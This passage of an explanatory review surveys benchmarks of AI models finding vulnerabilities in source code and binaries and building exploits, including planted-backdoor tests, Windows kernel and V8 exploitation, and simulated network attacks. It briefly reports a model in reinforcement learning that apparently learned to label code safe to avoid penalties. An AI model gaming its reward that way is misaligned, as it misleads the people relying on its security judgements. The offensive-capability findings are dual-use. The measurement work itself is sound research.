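| Help given to Claude Code | Vulnerabilities found, out of 118 |
|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 17 |
| The same, plus standard security tools | 36 |
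| Security tools and a structured testing procedure | 83 |

The structured procedure more than doubled the number found, without new training data. In a variant where fixed rules confirmed each finding, Claude found 68 and the team's specialised models found about as many. If the lack of failure records were the main obstacle, specialised training should have made more of a difference. But the choice of model did matter. Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 48 with the structured procedure and reported 45 false ones.

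Dahiya and colleagues conclude that cybersecurity needs specialised models, and they work at SuperIntel, which develops the two specialised models in the comparison. The company would benefit if people accepted this conclusion, though that doesn't make it wrong. The team also generated some of its training data from the same five applications it used for testing, which gave its own models an advantage in the tests. To support its argument, the team would need to compare two models that differ only in whether their training data included failed attempts, but it never trained such a pair.

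Other projects suggest that complete records of failure aren't essential. Yang and colleagues and the CTF-Dojo team both kept only sessions that ended in success, and still got large gains. A successful session can include many failed attempts, so these results are compatible with the weaker argument that a model benefits from seeing how someone recovers from a mistake. Nie and colleagues got better results after they removed explanations that had led to wrong answers and had the larger models try again with extra guidance.

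Developers can also generate failures through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its unsuccessful attempts as well as its successful ones. The lack of published failures should therefore matter less to a company with plenty of automatically graded exercises than to a small team that can only imitate existing records. But the grading has to be right. When Nie and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on hard examples, their model began to miss far more vulnerabilities. They suspect it learned to call code safe because that was the easiest way to avoid a penalty.

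## Tests of vulnerability discovery in binaries

The largest gain from security training so far, CyberFactory's, was on a test that gives the model the vulnerable program's source code, which attackers often don't have. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) cites a US government catalogue in which 46.5 percent of the vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited come from vendors that don't release their source. Tests on binaries measure how well finished models handle such software, and the help the models need gives some indication of whether they had to train on compiled code.

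Programs could find flaws in binaries before large language models existed. In August 2016, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven computer systems, each from a different team, received binaries that the organisers had deliberately written with flaws. Without human help, each system had to find the flaws, attack its rivals' copies and repair its own. The systems relied mainly on symbolic execution and on fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see which ones crash it. The winner, Mayhem, then entered a hacking contest against human teams and came last.

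The organisers had made the task easier by using a stripped-down operating system that offered programs only seven basic services. Even so, the contest showed that some of this work needs no training data, and today's agents still use similar tools.

Language models became good at finding vulnerabilities in binaries only recently. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, models from about mid-2024 routinely failed to find memory errors even in simple binaries. On the company's hardest private tasks, which include reverse engineering and building exploits, the leading models' average success rate rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60 percent late that year. Irregular credits better reasoning, better-curated training data and better scaffolding, but doesn't separate their effects.

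### Closed-source software

In *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026) built an agent called SLYP that looks for vulnerabilities in Windows binaries and then tries to prove they are real. They tested it on 20 components of Windows services, which run with more privileges than ordinary programs but accept requests from them. The components handle these requests in 379 entry functions. In 64 of these functions, two requests that arrive at almost the same moment can corrupt memory, for example when one frees memory that the other is still using.

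SLYP provides a model with a commercial decompiler, tools for tracing calls between functions, and a Windows machine for running test programs under a debugger. The researchers compared it with two general programming agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. By default, these agents had the decompiler and could look up functions, but they couldn't trace calls automatically or run anything. The last column of the table gives the number of cases in which an agent made the service crash and the debugger linked the crash to the reported flaw.

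| Agent | Model | Vulnerable functions found, out of 64 | False alarms | Cases confirmed, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLYP | GPT-5.4 | 64 | 2 | 23 |
| SLYP | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 4 | 27 |
| Codex, default tools | GPT-5.4 | 61 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Code, default tools | Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 17 | 0 |
| Codex, SLYP's tools | GPT-5.4 | 64 | 7 | 22 |
| Claude Code, SLYP's tools | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 | 4 | 26 |

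SLYP's perfect score comes with caveats. Lee and colleagues ran each agent three times and kept the best run for each component. The list of 64 flaws also comes partly from the agents' own findings, which the team checked by hand and Microsoft confirmed, so a flaw that everybody missed wouldn't lower any agent's score. The decompiler also used symbol files that Microsoft publishes, which restore many function names. Attackers can download those files too, but many other vendors don't publish any.

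The best confirmation rate, 67.5 percent, comes from attempts that each began with a report naming the vulnerable function or functions, so it doesn't measure how often SLYP gets from an unknown binary to a proven flaw. The default agents scored zero mostly because they lacked SLYP's tools, since both did about as well as SLYP once they had them.

The project has found 39 previously unknown flaws in Windows, eight of them in kernel drivers, and 23 of the 39 have received CVE numbers. Lee and colleagues had to rebuild and improve a conventional analyser for this type of flaw. It found at most 35 of the 64 functions, and the configuration that found 35 also raised 216 false alarms. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model they tried in SLYP, found 42 with seven false alarms.

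Anthropic has reported findings in a wider range of closed-source software, but in much less detail. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which the company published in April, describes a two-step process. The model first reconstructs plausible source code from a stripped binary, then looks for vulnerabilities in the reconstruction, with access to the original binary for checking. This check is important because a reconstruction can fail to preserve a vulnerability. In *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, up to a tenth of known vulnerabilities no longer caused a crash after a model tidied up the decompiled code.

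Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in closed-source browsers, operating systems and smartphone firmware, and turned some of them into working exploits. They left out the details because none of the vulnerabilities had a public fix at the time. They published cryptographic fingerprints of two reports so that outsiders can later verify that Anthropic had the reports in April. Their account is evidence that the model can find and exploit such vulnerabilities, but they gave no number of attempts or false-alarm rate for closed-source software, so readers can't tell how often it succeeds.

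### Open-source programs without their source

Other researchers compile open-source programs and withhold the source code from the model. This makes the answers easier to check, but the model may have seen the source during training.

Zheng, Jana and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, collected 20 known flaws from ten open-source projects. In each, a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for some data. The team compiled the programs without optimisation and removed the names. Their system, Veritas, first uses conventional program analysis to convert the binary to LLVM's intermediate representation and trace how outside input could reach a risky memory operation. GPT-5.4 then reads the functions along each path and judges whether the operation could go out of bounds. Finally, a group of agents runs the program and tries to trigger the suspected flaw.

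Veritas found 18 of the 20 flaws. It raised few false alarms, largely because of its last step, in which agents test the candidate flaws the model proposes. In seven program versions with nine known flaws in total, the model proposed 623 candidates, many of them duplicates or wrong. The agents tested all of them and confirmed no false ones. For the remaining programs, the team could test only 334 of 3,344 candidates, and the agents confirmed two false ones.

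A public test of planted backdoors had far more false alarms. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) added backdoors to four open-source network programs, three written in C and one in Rust. One web server, for example, would run any command an attacker put in an undocumented request field. An agent received the binary and free analysis tools such as Ghidra, and usually had to give the address of the backdoored function.

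Claude Opus 4.6 did best in the original February 2026 results, solving 49 percent of the tasks. On clean programs, models falsely reported a problem 28 percent of the time. Grabowski and colleagues would want practical malware detection to have a false-positive rate below 0.001 percent, because nearly all software is harmless and even a small error rate would produce far more false alarms than real finds.

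The software company Quesma, which runs the test, later added more models, and its *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* gives results for 26 models on 33 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached 49 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 17 percent, while GPT-5.2-Codex at a very high effort setting found 46 percent of the backdoors with no false alarms. The top-scoring models date from early 2026 or before, so current models could probably score well above them.

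A planted backdoor also differs from an accidental flaw in that someone added it on purpose, and it may stand out as code that doesn't belong in the program. One of the test's creators called the tasks entry level in a Hacker News discussion.

### Compiled code, tools or recall

Models could succeed at these tests because training made them familiar with compiled code, because conventional tools turned the binary into something close to source, or because they recognised a program whose source they had seen. A model familiar with compiled code should do well with assembly and no decompiler. If success depends mainly on the tools, results should change when the tools change and the model stays the same. If it depends on recall, models should do worse on private programs than on public ones of similar difficulty.

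The evidence is strongest for the effect of tools. When Lee and colleagues gave Claude Code SLYP's tools, it found 62 vulnerable functions, up from 49 with the same model. In Veritas, program analysis narrowed each path to about five functions on average before the model read anything, and these paths covered all 20 flaws. Following function calls alone would have required 409 functions per case to cover them all, and would have correctly connected the steps of only six flaws. Grabowski and colleagues had to leave out programs written in Go because the free decompilers couldn't handle them. Ghidra took 40 minutes just to load one Go web server, and its output was wrong.

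Nobody seems to have tested whether a strong agent can find the same vulnerabilities in assembly without a decompiler. The closest test used much smaller models. *VulDec* (Grasso, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) trained one to detect vulnerable functions directly from assembly, and it classified every function as safe. A similar-sized model that worked from reconstructed source found 28 percent of the vulnerable functions in its test. The form of the code may not explain the whole difference, because the models had different designs and about 11 percent of the functions in the assembly test were vulnerable, compared with 3 percent in the source test. But the result fits Kohli and colleagues' finding that a general model decompiles much better from pseudo-C than from assembly.

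Spence and colleagues' SRE-Bench tests whether an agent can work out what an unfamiliar binary does, for example well enough to communicate over a secret network protocol. It doesn't ask for vulnerabilities, but finding flaws in closed-source software requires the same skill. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs, averaging about 17,000 lines each, and the tools to grade the tasks. They compiled the programs into 262 binaries with six tasks each.

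As in the decompilation tests, most models did better on binaries from C than on those from Rust or Go. Spence and colleagues again suggest that C-like decompiler output and C-heavy training data may be the causes. GPT-6 Astra did better on Go than on C, averaging 5.89 tasks out of six for Go and 5.22 for C. However, its refusals left only 181 gradable binaries, so its scores for the two languages may cover different sets of tasks.

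Removing names from the binaries cut the scores of the four weakest models by 50 to 71 percent and those of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 by 10 to 15 percent. It made no difference to GPT-6 Astra's score. The weaker models apparently relied more on words left in the binary than on understanding its instructions.

Spence and colleagues also protected some of the programs with encryption and other measures that make analysis harder, so that ordinary tools no longer gave a readable view of the code. Most models still relied on such a view to succeed. Fable 5.1's average fell from 5.33 tasks to 0.32, and Sol's from 4.69 to 2.50. Astra's fell by only 0.10, because it consistently recovered the hidden code.

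To test for recall, Spence and colleagues compared three file compression programs: a small private one, a public one with about 200 changed lines, and a large private one. They compiled each program in eight ways. The table shows how many of the eight binaries each model solved completely and the average cost per binary.

| Compression program | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small and private, about 1,100 lines | 8 ($0.90) | 8 ($1.60) |
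| Public, with about 200 lines changed | 8 ($2.19) | 8 ($2.78) |
| Large and private | 7 ($31.45) | 3 ($24.37) |

The public program was almost as easy for the models as the small one, probably because they recognised it. The comparison doesn't prove this, though, since the large private program may also use a harder compression method. A better control would be a model trained on the private program's source code.

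Recall of training data can't explain all of the successes. The programs and protections in SRE-Bench are private, yet GPT-6 Astra, run without safeguards or a spending limit, completely solved 88 percent of the binaries in a single attempt, on average. The Windows flaws that SLYP discovered weren't public, and Microsoft fixed them after the tested models' training data ended. Leaked Windows source code probably doesn't explain them either, at least for the print workflow service, which is newer than the leaked versions.

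Recognising a program can mislead a model. Grabowski and colleagues modified dnsmasq, a widely used network program, by adding a backdoor that ran commands from incoming messages. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran commands. But it didn't check where the commands came from, and dismissed the code as part of dnsmasq's existing feature for running scripts.

Some backdoors may also be easy to guess. A commenter on Hacker News used Opus 4.6 to repeat one task in which the backdoor was in a remote-login program's password check. Before opening the binary, Claude wrote that it would look at password checks. The commenter also reported that no agent found a similar backdoor in another function of that program, and that Claude had reported a backdoor in both runs on the clean version. This is one person's informal check, but some correct answers may have come from general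 knowledge about where people hide backdoors, which a model could get from ordinary security articles.

The amount of effort allowed during a test can affect the results as much as any of this. On SRE-Bench, again without safeguards or a spending limit, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 5.8 percent of the binaries at medium effort and 55.8 percent at maximum. GPT-5.2-Codex found 9 percent of the planted backdoors in Quesma's first run and 46 percent at the very high setting. Failure at a low setting therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model's training lacked something.

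A model trained without compiled code could therefore probably still find flaws in ordinary binaries by using a decompiler, in line with what the decompilation tests suggested about paired data. Leaving out compiled code might matter more where decompilers fail, as with protected programs, but this is a guess because no tested model is known to have trained without compiled code.

### The same flaws with and without source

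Measuring how much source code helps requires a test in which an agent looks for the same flaws in source code and in binaries. In a test close to this, Zheng and colleagues gave general programming agents either the source code or the stripped binaries of the programs they used to test Veritas. Some versions of Claude Code also had written guidance on finding vulnerabilities. The team counted false alarms in the seven program versions for which it checked every report.

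| System | Works from | Flaws found, out of 20 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | source | 7 | 186 |
| Claude Code with guidance | source | 5 | 77 |
| Codex | source | 5 | 24 |
| Claude Code with guidance | stripped binary | 5 | 10 |
| Veritas | stripped binary | 18 | 0 |

Claude Code's best result with source code was 35 percent, compared with 25 percent without it, a difference of two flaws. The two versions with guidance scored the same, but their guidance differed. The source version had general advice on reviewing C code, while the team wrote the binary version's advice specifically for out-of-bounds flaws and gave that version Veritas's analysis tools. Better advice may have made up for the missing source code.

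The two versions with guidance also found mostly different flaws. Both found the two flaws in giflib, an image library, but the binary version's other three were in projects where the source version found nothing. With so few flaws and so little overlap, the true gap could easily be larger or smaller than the difference between their totals.

A tool with access to the source code can still misjudge whether the code is vulnerable. In one case, Claude Code found the vulnerable function in the source but overlooked a multiplication in the size calculation, so it concluded that the program reserved enough memory. Veritas found this flaw by analysing the binary and confirmed it by running the program.

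Grasso and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, although with a much weaker detector. They ran the same trained model on more than a thousand functions from three projects that it hadn't seen in training, first as reconstructed source and then as the original. In both cases it found about 28 percent of the vulnerable functions, and only about 14 percent of its alarms were correct, so working from reconstructed source barely affected its performance. But a detector with six out of seven alarms wrong may not be using the details that decompilation loses, and a better one might perform better on the original. The test also included only a few dozen vulnerable functions, 3 percent of the total.

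Spence and colleagues argue for a much wider gap. They note that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 are strong at security work on source code but completely solved only 31.5 and 26.9 percent of the gradable binaries in the public version of SRE-Bench. However, the SRE-Bench tasks differ in kind from the source-code tests, and many of the binaries had protections with no counterpart in those tests. The scores show that binaries can be hard, but they don't measure how much easier the same tasks would be with the source code.

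The gap on optimised commercial software is still unknown. Zheng and colleagues compiled their programs without optimisation, which keeps the binary closer to the source, and Lee and colleagues had no Windows source to give their agents. A software company could measure the gap on its own products by giving one agent the source and an identical agent the shipped binary, with the same instructions and time limit.

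## Tests of automated exploitation

In exploitation tests, a model usually receives a known flaw and must produce a working exploit, whereas most tests of vulnerability discovery end once the model has pointed to a flaw or crashed the program. Security researchers publish exploits for many known flaws, so a model that succeeds may be repeating one from its training data.

A model that has never seen an exploit for a particular flaw may still know, from articles about other flaws, how such exploits tend to work. General techniques learned this way often work against new flaws, whereas memorised exploits rarely do. The tests published so far are fairly good at ruling out memorised exploits but much worse at showing where a model learned a technique.

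### What a public description added in 2024

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent on 15 publicly known flaws, most of them in web software. The agent was 91 lines of code and gave a model a browser, a command line and web search. Given the public description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87 percent) in at least one of five attempts. Without the descriptions, it exploited one (7 percent).

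The drop shows how much GPT-4 depended on information in the prompt rather than in its weights, the numbers that hold what a model has learned. The descriptions identified which part of the software to attack and roughly what was wrong there. If GPT-4 had memorised these flaws, it should have done better without the descriptions. It had little chance to memorise 11 of the flaws, because they became public after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. It still exploited nine of those 11 when it had the description.

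The model's weights clearly mattered too, since GPT-3.5 and eight open models had the same descriptions and exploited none of the flaws. Many of the descriptions don't explain how to carry out the attack, so GPT-4 had to supply the method or look for it online. The web search is a weakness in the design because the agent could have found articles about even the newest flaws. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, disagreed with the paper's conclusions and noted that most of the flaws belonged to a few types common in web software. Introductory security texts cover those types thoroughly, so techniques learned in training are a likely explanation for GPT-4's success.

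Missing knowledge only partly explains GPT-4's 7 percent success rate without the descriptions. It identified the right flaw in a third of the cases but exploited only one of them. It also took slightly fewer actions on average than with the descriptions (21.3 compared with 24.3), although it had much more to search. Schneier's *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities* reproduces the abstract of a follow-up study in which teams of agents exploited flaws that nobody had described to them. According to the abstract, the earlier failures came from poor exploration and planning, which a better scaffold can partly fix without new training data.

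### New flaws with no exploit to recall

The security researcher Sean Heelan tested recall more directly in January 2026, using a non-public flaw that one of his own agents had discovered. The training data therefore couldn't have contained an exploit for it. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) describes how agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 attacked QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. Heelan set six scenarios with different defences and goals, and checked each exploit by testing whether it did something that QuickJS normally can't do.

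The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four. Most solutions took less than an hour. In the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 needed just over three hours and 50 million tokens, and the successful run cost about $50.

This rules out a memorised exploit about as well as any test could. According to Heelan, the agents developed their exploits by reading the source code, debugging, and trial and error. But the exploits got past the defences through known gaps that human exploit developers also use, and only the combination of steps was new.

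GPT-5.2's answer to the hardest scenario may be an exception. Heelan hadn't seen the approach before and couldn't find it online, though he wouldn't be surprised if professionals already knew it. If they know it but have never written about it, GPT-5.2 probably worked it out itself. QuickJS is a much easier target than a browser, with at most about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox.

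Anthropic later ran a similar test on harder software. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The flaws dated from January and February 2026, after every model's knowledge cutoff, and the models had no internet access. They received what an attacker would have on the day of the fix: the old and new binaries, decompiled code, a comparison of the two versions and Microsoft's short advisory. Each model had three attempts per flaw.

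| Model | Crashed Windows through the flaw | Gained full control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 0 |

The pattern was similar on 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview triggered 14 and built exploits for eight, while Opus 4.8 triggered 11 and built exploits for two. The models evidently differ much more in their ability to turn a crash into an exploit than in their ability to turn a patch into a crash.

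Anthropic was testing its own products, but memorised exploits can't easily explain the Windows result, because the flaws became public too late. The help in the prompt can't explain the gap between the models either, since they all had the same files. The gap must come from something in Mythos Preview's size or training, but this test can't identify the specific cause.

### Grading the steps towards an exploit

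A test that records only success or failure doesn't show how close a model came. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploitation into 16 capabilities that a program can check. It uses 41 flaws, all reported in 2024 or later, in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and many other products. For each flaw, the model receives V8's source code, a short description of the flaw, and the patch that fixed it. It then has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one tool use.

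The capabilities form five tiers, from lowest to highest: reaching the vulnerable code, triggering the flaw, controlling memory inside V8's sandbox (a barrier meant to contain an attack), accessing memory outside the sandbox, and controlling what the program executes. V8's normal defences stay on throughout. The table shows for how many of the 41 flaws each model reached each tier in at least one of three attempts.

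| Model | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Access outside it | Ran its own code | Mean cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
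| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |

Nearly every model reached the vulnerable code almost every time, but that mostly required reading the patch. Only Mythos Preview regularly escaped the sandbox. Lee and Brumley don't think more turns would have helped the others, because the failed attempts didn't cluster at the 300-turn limit. These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and Anthropic has since released Mythos 5, which the research group Epoch AI describes as a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks.

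The scaffold made some difference. In Codex, GPT-5.5 achieved code execution on one flaw, at about a fifth of the usual cost per attempt. With automatic reminders to keep going and submit partial work, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13, but Gemini did so on only 8, down from 16.

The public leaderboard gives somewhat higher results than the paper. With reminders, Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two, according to The Decoder's report on the leaderboard, compared with 16 and none in the paper. Accounts of who ran the tests also differ. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic supplied credits but had no involvement in the measurements. Anthropic writes that it ran all the Claude models itself for the leaderboard results and that the benchmark's developers verified the transcripts. The paper and the leaderboard may be based on different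 runs.

Lee and Brumley took some precautions against memorised exploits. The grader rearranges memory between rounds, so an exploit with addresses copied from an article will fail. An automatic audit found 429 submissions with fixed addresses, and none of them earned credit. But a published exploit that calculates its addresses each time it runs could still pass. The instructions also told models to ignore anything they thought they knew about the flaw, but an instruction can't remove that knowledge from their weights.

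The transcripts are better evidence. In them, Lee and Brumley saw models recall general techniques and types of flaw, then build on the patch they were given, though they don't claim to have excluded memorisation in every case. In one case, Mythos Preview succeeded by a route that Lee and the original exploit's developer had discussed in private and rejected as too complex to work reliably. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley also works, says the model produced the first exploit for one flaw on x86-64 processors. Neither exploit could have been copied from a published one unless the experts didn't know about it.

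### A wider range of software

*ExploitGym* (2026) tests a wider range of targets with a simpler measure of success. Its 898 tasks are based on real flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into an exploit that retrieves a secret. The main test ran with the usual defences off, and the researchers then repeated the successful tasks with them on.

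| Model | Retrieved the secret | Did so through the given flaw | Still succeeded with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

The totals for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 aren't quite comparable. Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, and only Claude judged whether its exploits used the intended flaw. For GPT-5.5, a second judge based on OpenAI's model also checked. Compared with 58 human judgements, Claude made two mistakes, too few to change the results much. In both, it gave credit for exploiting an unrelated flaw.

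Refusals and early stopping partly explain some of the low scores. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds and GLM-5.1 refused 23, while Opus 4.7 and Gemini often stopped early because they judged a flaw unexploitable.

The gap between the first two columns of results comes from agents that used a different flaw from the one they were given. Usually they had noticed a more useful flaw nearby, but sometimes they gave up on the original and searched for another. Much of this is probably general skill, but many tasks involve old versions of software, and the researchers acknowledge that agents may already know about other flaws in them. An agent that appears to discover such a flaw could be remembering a public advisory.

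The researchers see less risk of recall in the exploits themselves, because complete solutions aren't widely available for most tasks. Some of the kernel tasks come from a Google programme whose entries include a working exploit and a written explanation, while others come from an automatic testing service that supplies only a program that triggers the flaw. Comparing success rates between the two groups would give some evidence about recall, provided the flaws were equally hard to exploit.

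In one test, GPT-5.4 was very unlikely to be recalling a specific exploit, because an automatic tool had reported the V8 flaw in October 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff. The supplied input stopped a developer version of V8 but did no damage to the normal version. GPT-5.4 still turned it into a working exploit when V8's defences were off, but could not when they were on.

The exploits that worked despite the defences suggest a role for training data. *ExploitGym* describes how agents escaped V8's sandbox using known methods, and cites earlier publications that explain those methods. The models had no open web access during the test, so they had probably either learned these methods from their training data or rediscovered them.

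Given six hours, Opus 4.6 had about 15 exploits after the first 30 minutes and made almost no progress after that, while Mythos Preview was still finding new ones well after two hours. Mythos Preview's later successes suggest that persistence and learning from failed attempts contribute a good deal, since most successes should come early if exploitation is mainly a matter of remembering the right technique.

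### Attacks on whole networks

An exploit for one program is usually only one step in an attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, simulates the other steps too. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from scouting to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 had the next highest average, at 16 steps.

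Mythos Preview also solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. It failed on a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment. However, it got stuck in the network's ordinary office systems, so the failure is little evidence either way about its ability to attack industrial ones.

AISI concludes that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access. The simulations have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI can't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended organisation. The other tests can't show this either. Heelan notes about his own results that an agent can fail any number of times while developing an exploit offline, but a single mistake inside somebody's network may end the attack.

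A few weeks later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. The difference between three and six successes could be luck, but no earlier model had finished Cooling Tower. AISI doesn't say what changed between the two versions of Mythos Preview, but they presumably share most of their pretraining, so the improvement more likely came from later training than from new security texts.

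AISI also estimates the length of task that a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months for security tasks. Data from METR, which measures the same thing for general software work, implied a doubling every 4.2 months. If offensive skill came from a few specialised data sources, there would be no particular reason for the two rates to be so close. The match is only suggestive, though, because developers may have added security data and other code at a similar pace.

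### Technique from text or from practice

Memorised exploits probably do not explain most of what the strongest models can do. Heelan's flaw was private, the Windows flaws were too recent to have been memorised, and Mythos Preview found at least one route that experts had rejected. It is much harder to say how much of their technique the models learned from published writing. Public articles explain how common defences work and where they fail, and models may learn this well enough to apply it to flaws that nobody has written about. That explanation fits Heelan's exploits, which used known gaps in defences, and the sandbox escapes in *ExploitGym*, which were also known.

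ExploitBench provides another hint in the same direction. Most models did best on one kind of flaw in V8's code for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in a browser. Lee and Brumley say the path from such a flaw to control inside the sandbox is short and documented. But they also say the relevant code is compact and easy to reason about, so documentation may not be why the models did well. Mythos Preview succeeded on several kinds of flaw, including kinds where the other models built almost nothing.

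Training on articles about exploitation can't be enough on its own. Haiku 4.5 and Mythos Preview come from the same company and probably trained on many of the same public articles, yet Haiku never gained control of memory in ExploitBench. None of these tests can show whether such articles are necessary, because no tested model is known to have trained without them.

A training experiment could separate the two sources. It would need four models that differ only in whether they read exploitation articles and whether they practised on automatically graded exercises, with neutral text and ordinary programming exercises as substitutes. Call their average scores on new flaws as follows:

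| | No exploitation practice | Exploitation practice |
|---|---|---|
| No exploitation articles | A | B |
| Exploitation articles | C | D |

C − A measures the effect of the articles alone, B − A measures the effect of practice alone, and D − B measures how much the articles still add once a model has practised. If D − B were close to zero while B was high, practice could replace the reading. B might instead stay near A if a model that had never read about exploitation had no successes for training to strengthen. The articles would then matter mainly by helping the model reach its first successes.

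A cheaper test uses models that are already trained. Researchers could pick a technique with a known publication date and test whether models whose training ended before and after that date can exploit flaws that require it. A model from before that date that used the technique would have discovered it rather than learned it from a published description. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so the comparison would also need flaws that don't require the technique, to measure how much of the improvement is general. The publication date is an imperfect cutoff because experts often know a technique long before anyone describes it in public, and an older text may contain most of the idea under another name.

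Fang and colleagues' design could be extended by explaining both the flaw and the technique to a weak model. If the model then succeeded, it had probably lacked the knowledge. If it still failed, it lacked the ability to apply the technique, and more articles in its training data would probably not have helped much.

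## Developers' comparisons of models with and without cyber training

Some developers have begun to say which of their models received cyber training, meaning security exercises or texts that a developer adds on purpose. Comparing those models with ones that didn't receive it can serve as a natural experiment, although nobody designed the comparison. Anthropic's comparisons are the most useful, because the company runs many of the same tests on each new model and says it kept some models away from cyber tasks.

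### What Anthropic says it left out

Anthropic states in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, as it had with the model's predecessor, Opus 4.8. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic writes that it "did not deliberately train" the model on such tasks, which is slightly weaker wording. It wrote the same about Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model. Under the weaker wording, Anthropic might have left in any hacking exercises that were already among its training tasks, rather than removing them.

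Neither wording rules out training data that included security articles and exploit code from ordinary web pages. If one of the models that wrote Opus 5's synthetic data was good at security work, Opus 5 may have learned some of that model's methods, as OpenAegis did from GLM 5.2. Opus 5 therefore had little or no targeted practice but probably has a good deal of security knowledge.

The only evidence for all of this is Anthropic's own statements. The company's system card for Opus 4.8 describes the training data and the cyber tests but doesn't mention a decision to avoid cyber training.

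The scores below come from tests with safeguards off, because safeguards could change a model's score even when its training is the same. With safeguards on, Opus 4.8's success rate on CyberGym fell from 78.8 to 1.0 percent. Comparing Claude Fable 5 with Claude Mythos 5 isn't evidence about training either, because Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

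Anthropic relies heavily on two tests of its own. The first is named after Google's OSS-Fuzz service and uses programs from it. The test has about 830 entry points from 228 projects, where an entry point is a place where the service feeds input into a program. The model gets an entry point but no hint about any flaw. It has to find a flaw and then get as far as it can towards an exploit. A crash caused by a memory error earns 0.2 points, and increasing control over the program's memory earns 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. A model earns the full point if it can redirect what the program executes, which Anthropic counts as a complete exploit.

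The second test, Firefox 147, gives the model crashes from 50 categories that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in that version of the browser. The model works out which crashes are useful and tries to build an exploit that copies a secret file. It gets half a point for controlling one of the processor's registers and a full point for a working exploit. Anthropic runs the browser's JavaScript engine on its own, without the sandbox and other defences around it, so even an exploit that earns a full point is far from a working attack on somebody's browser.

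The table also includes results from ExploitBench, the test on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Anthropic ran ten attempts on each of the 41 flaws and gave the model reminders to keep going in half of the attempts.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 divided by Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% or 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 0.99 |
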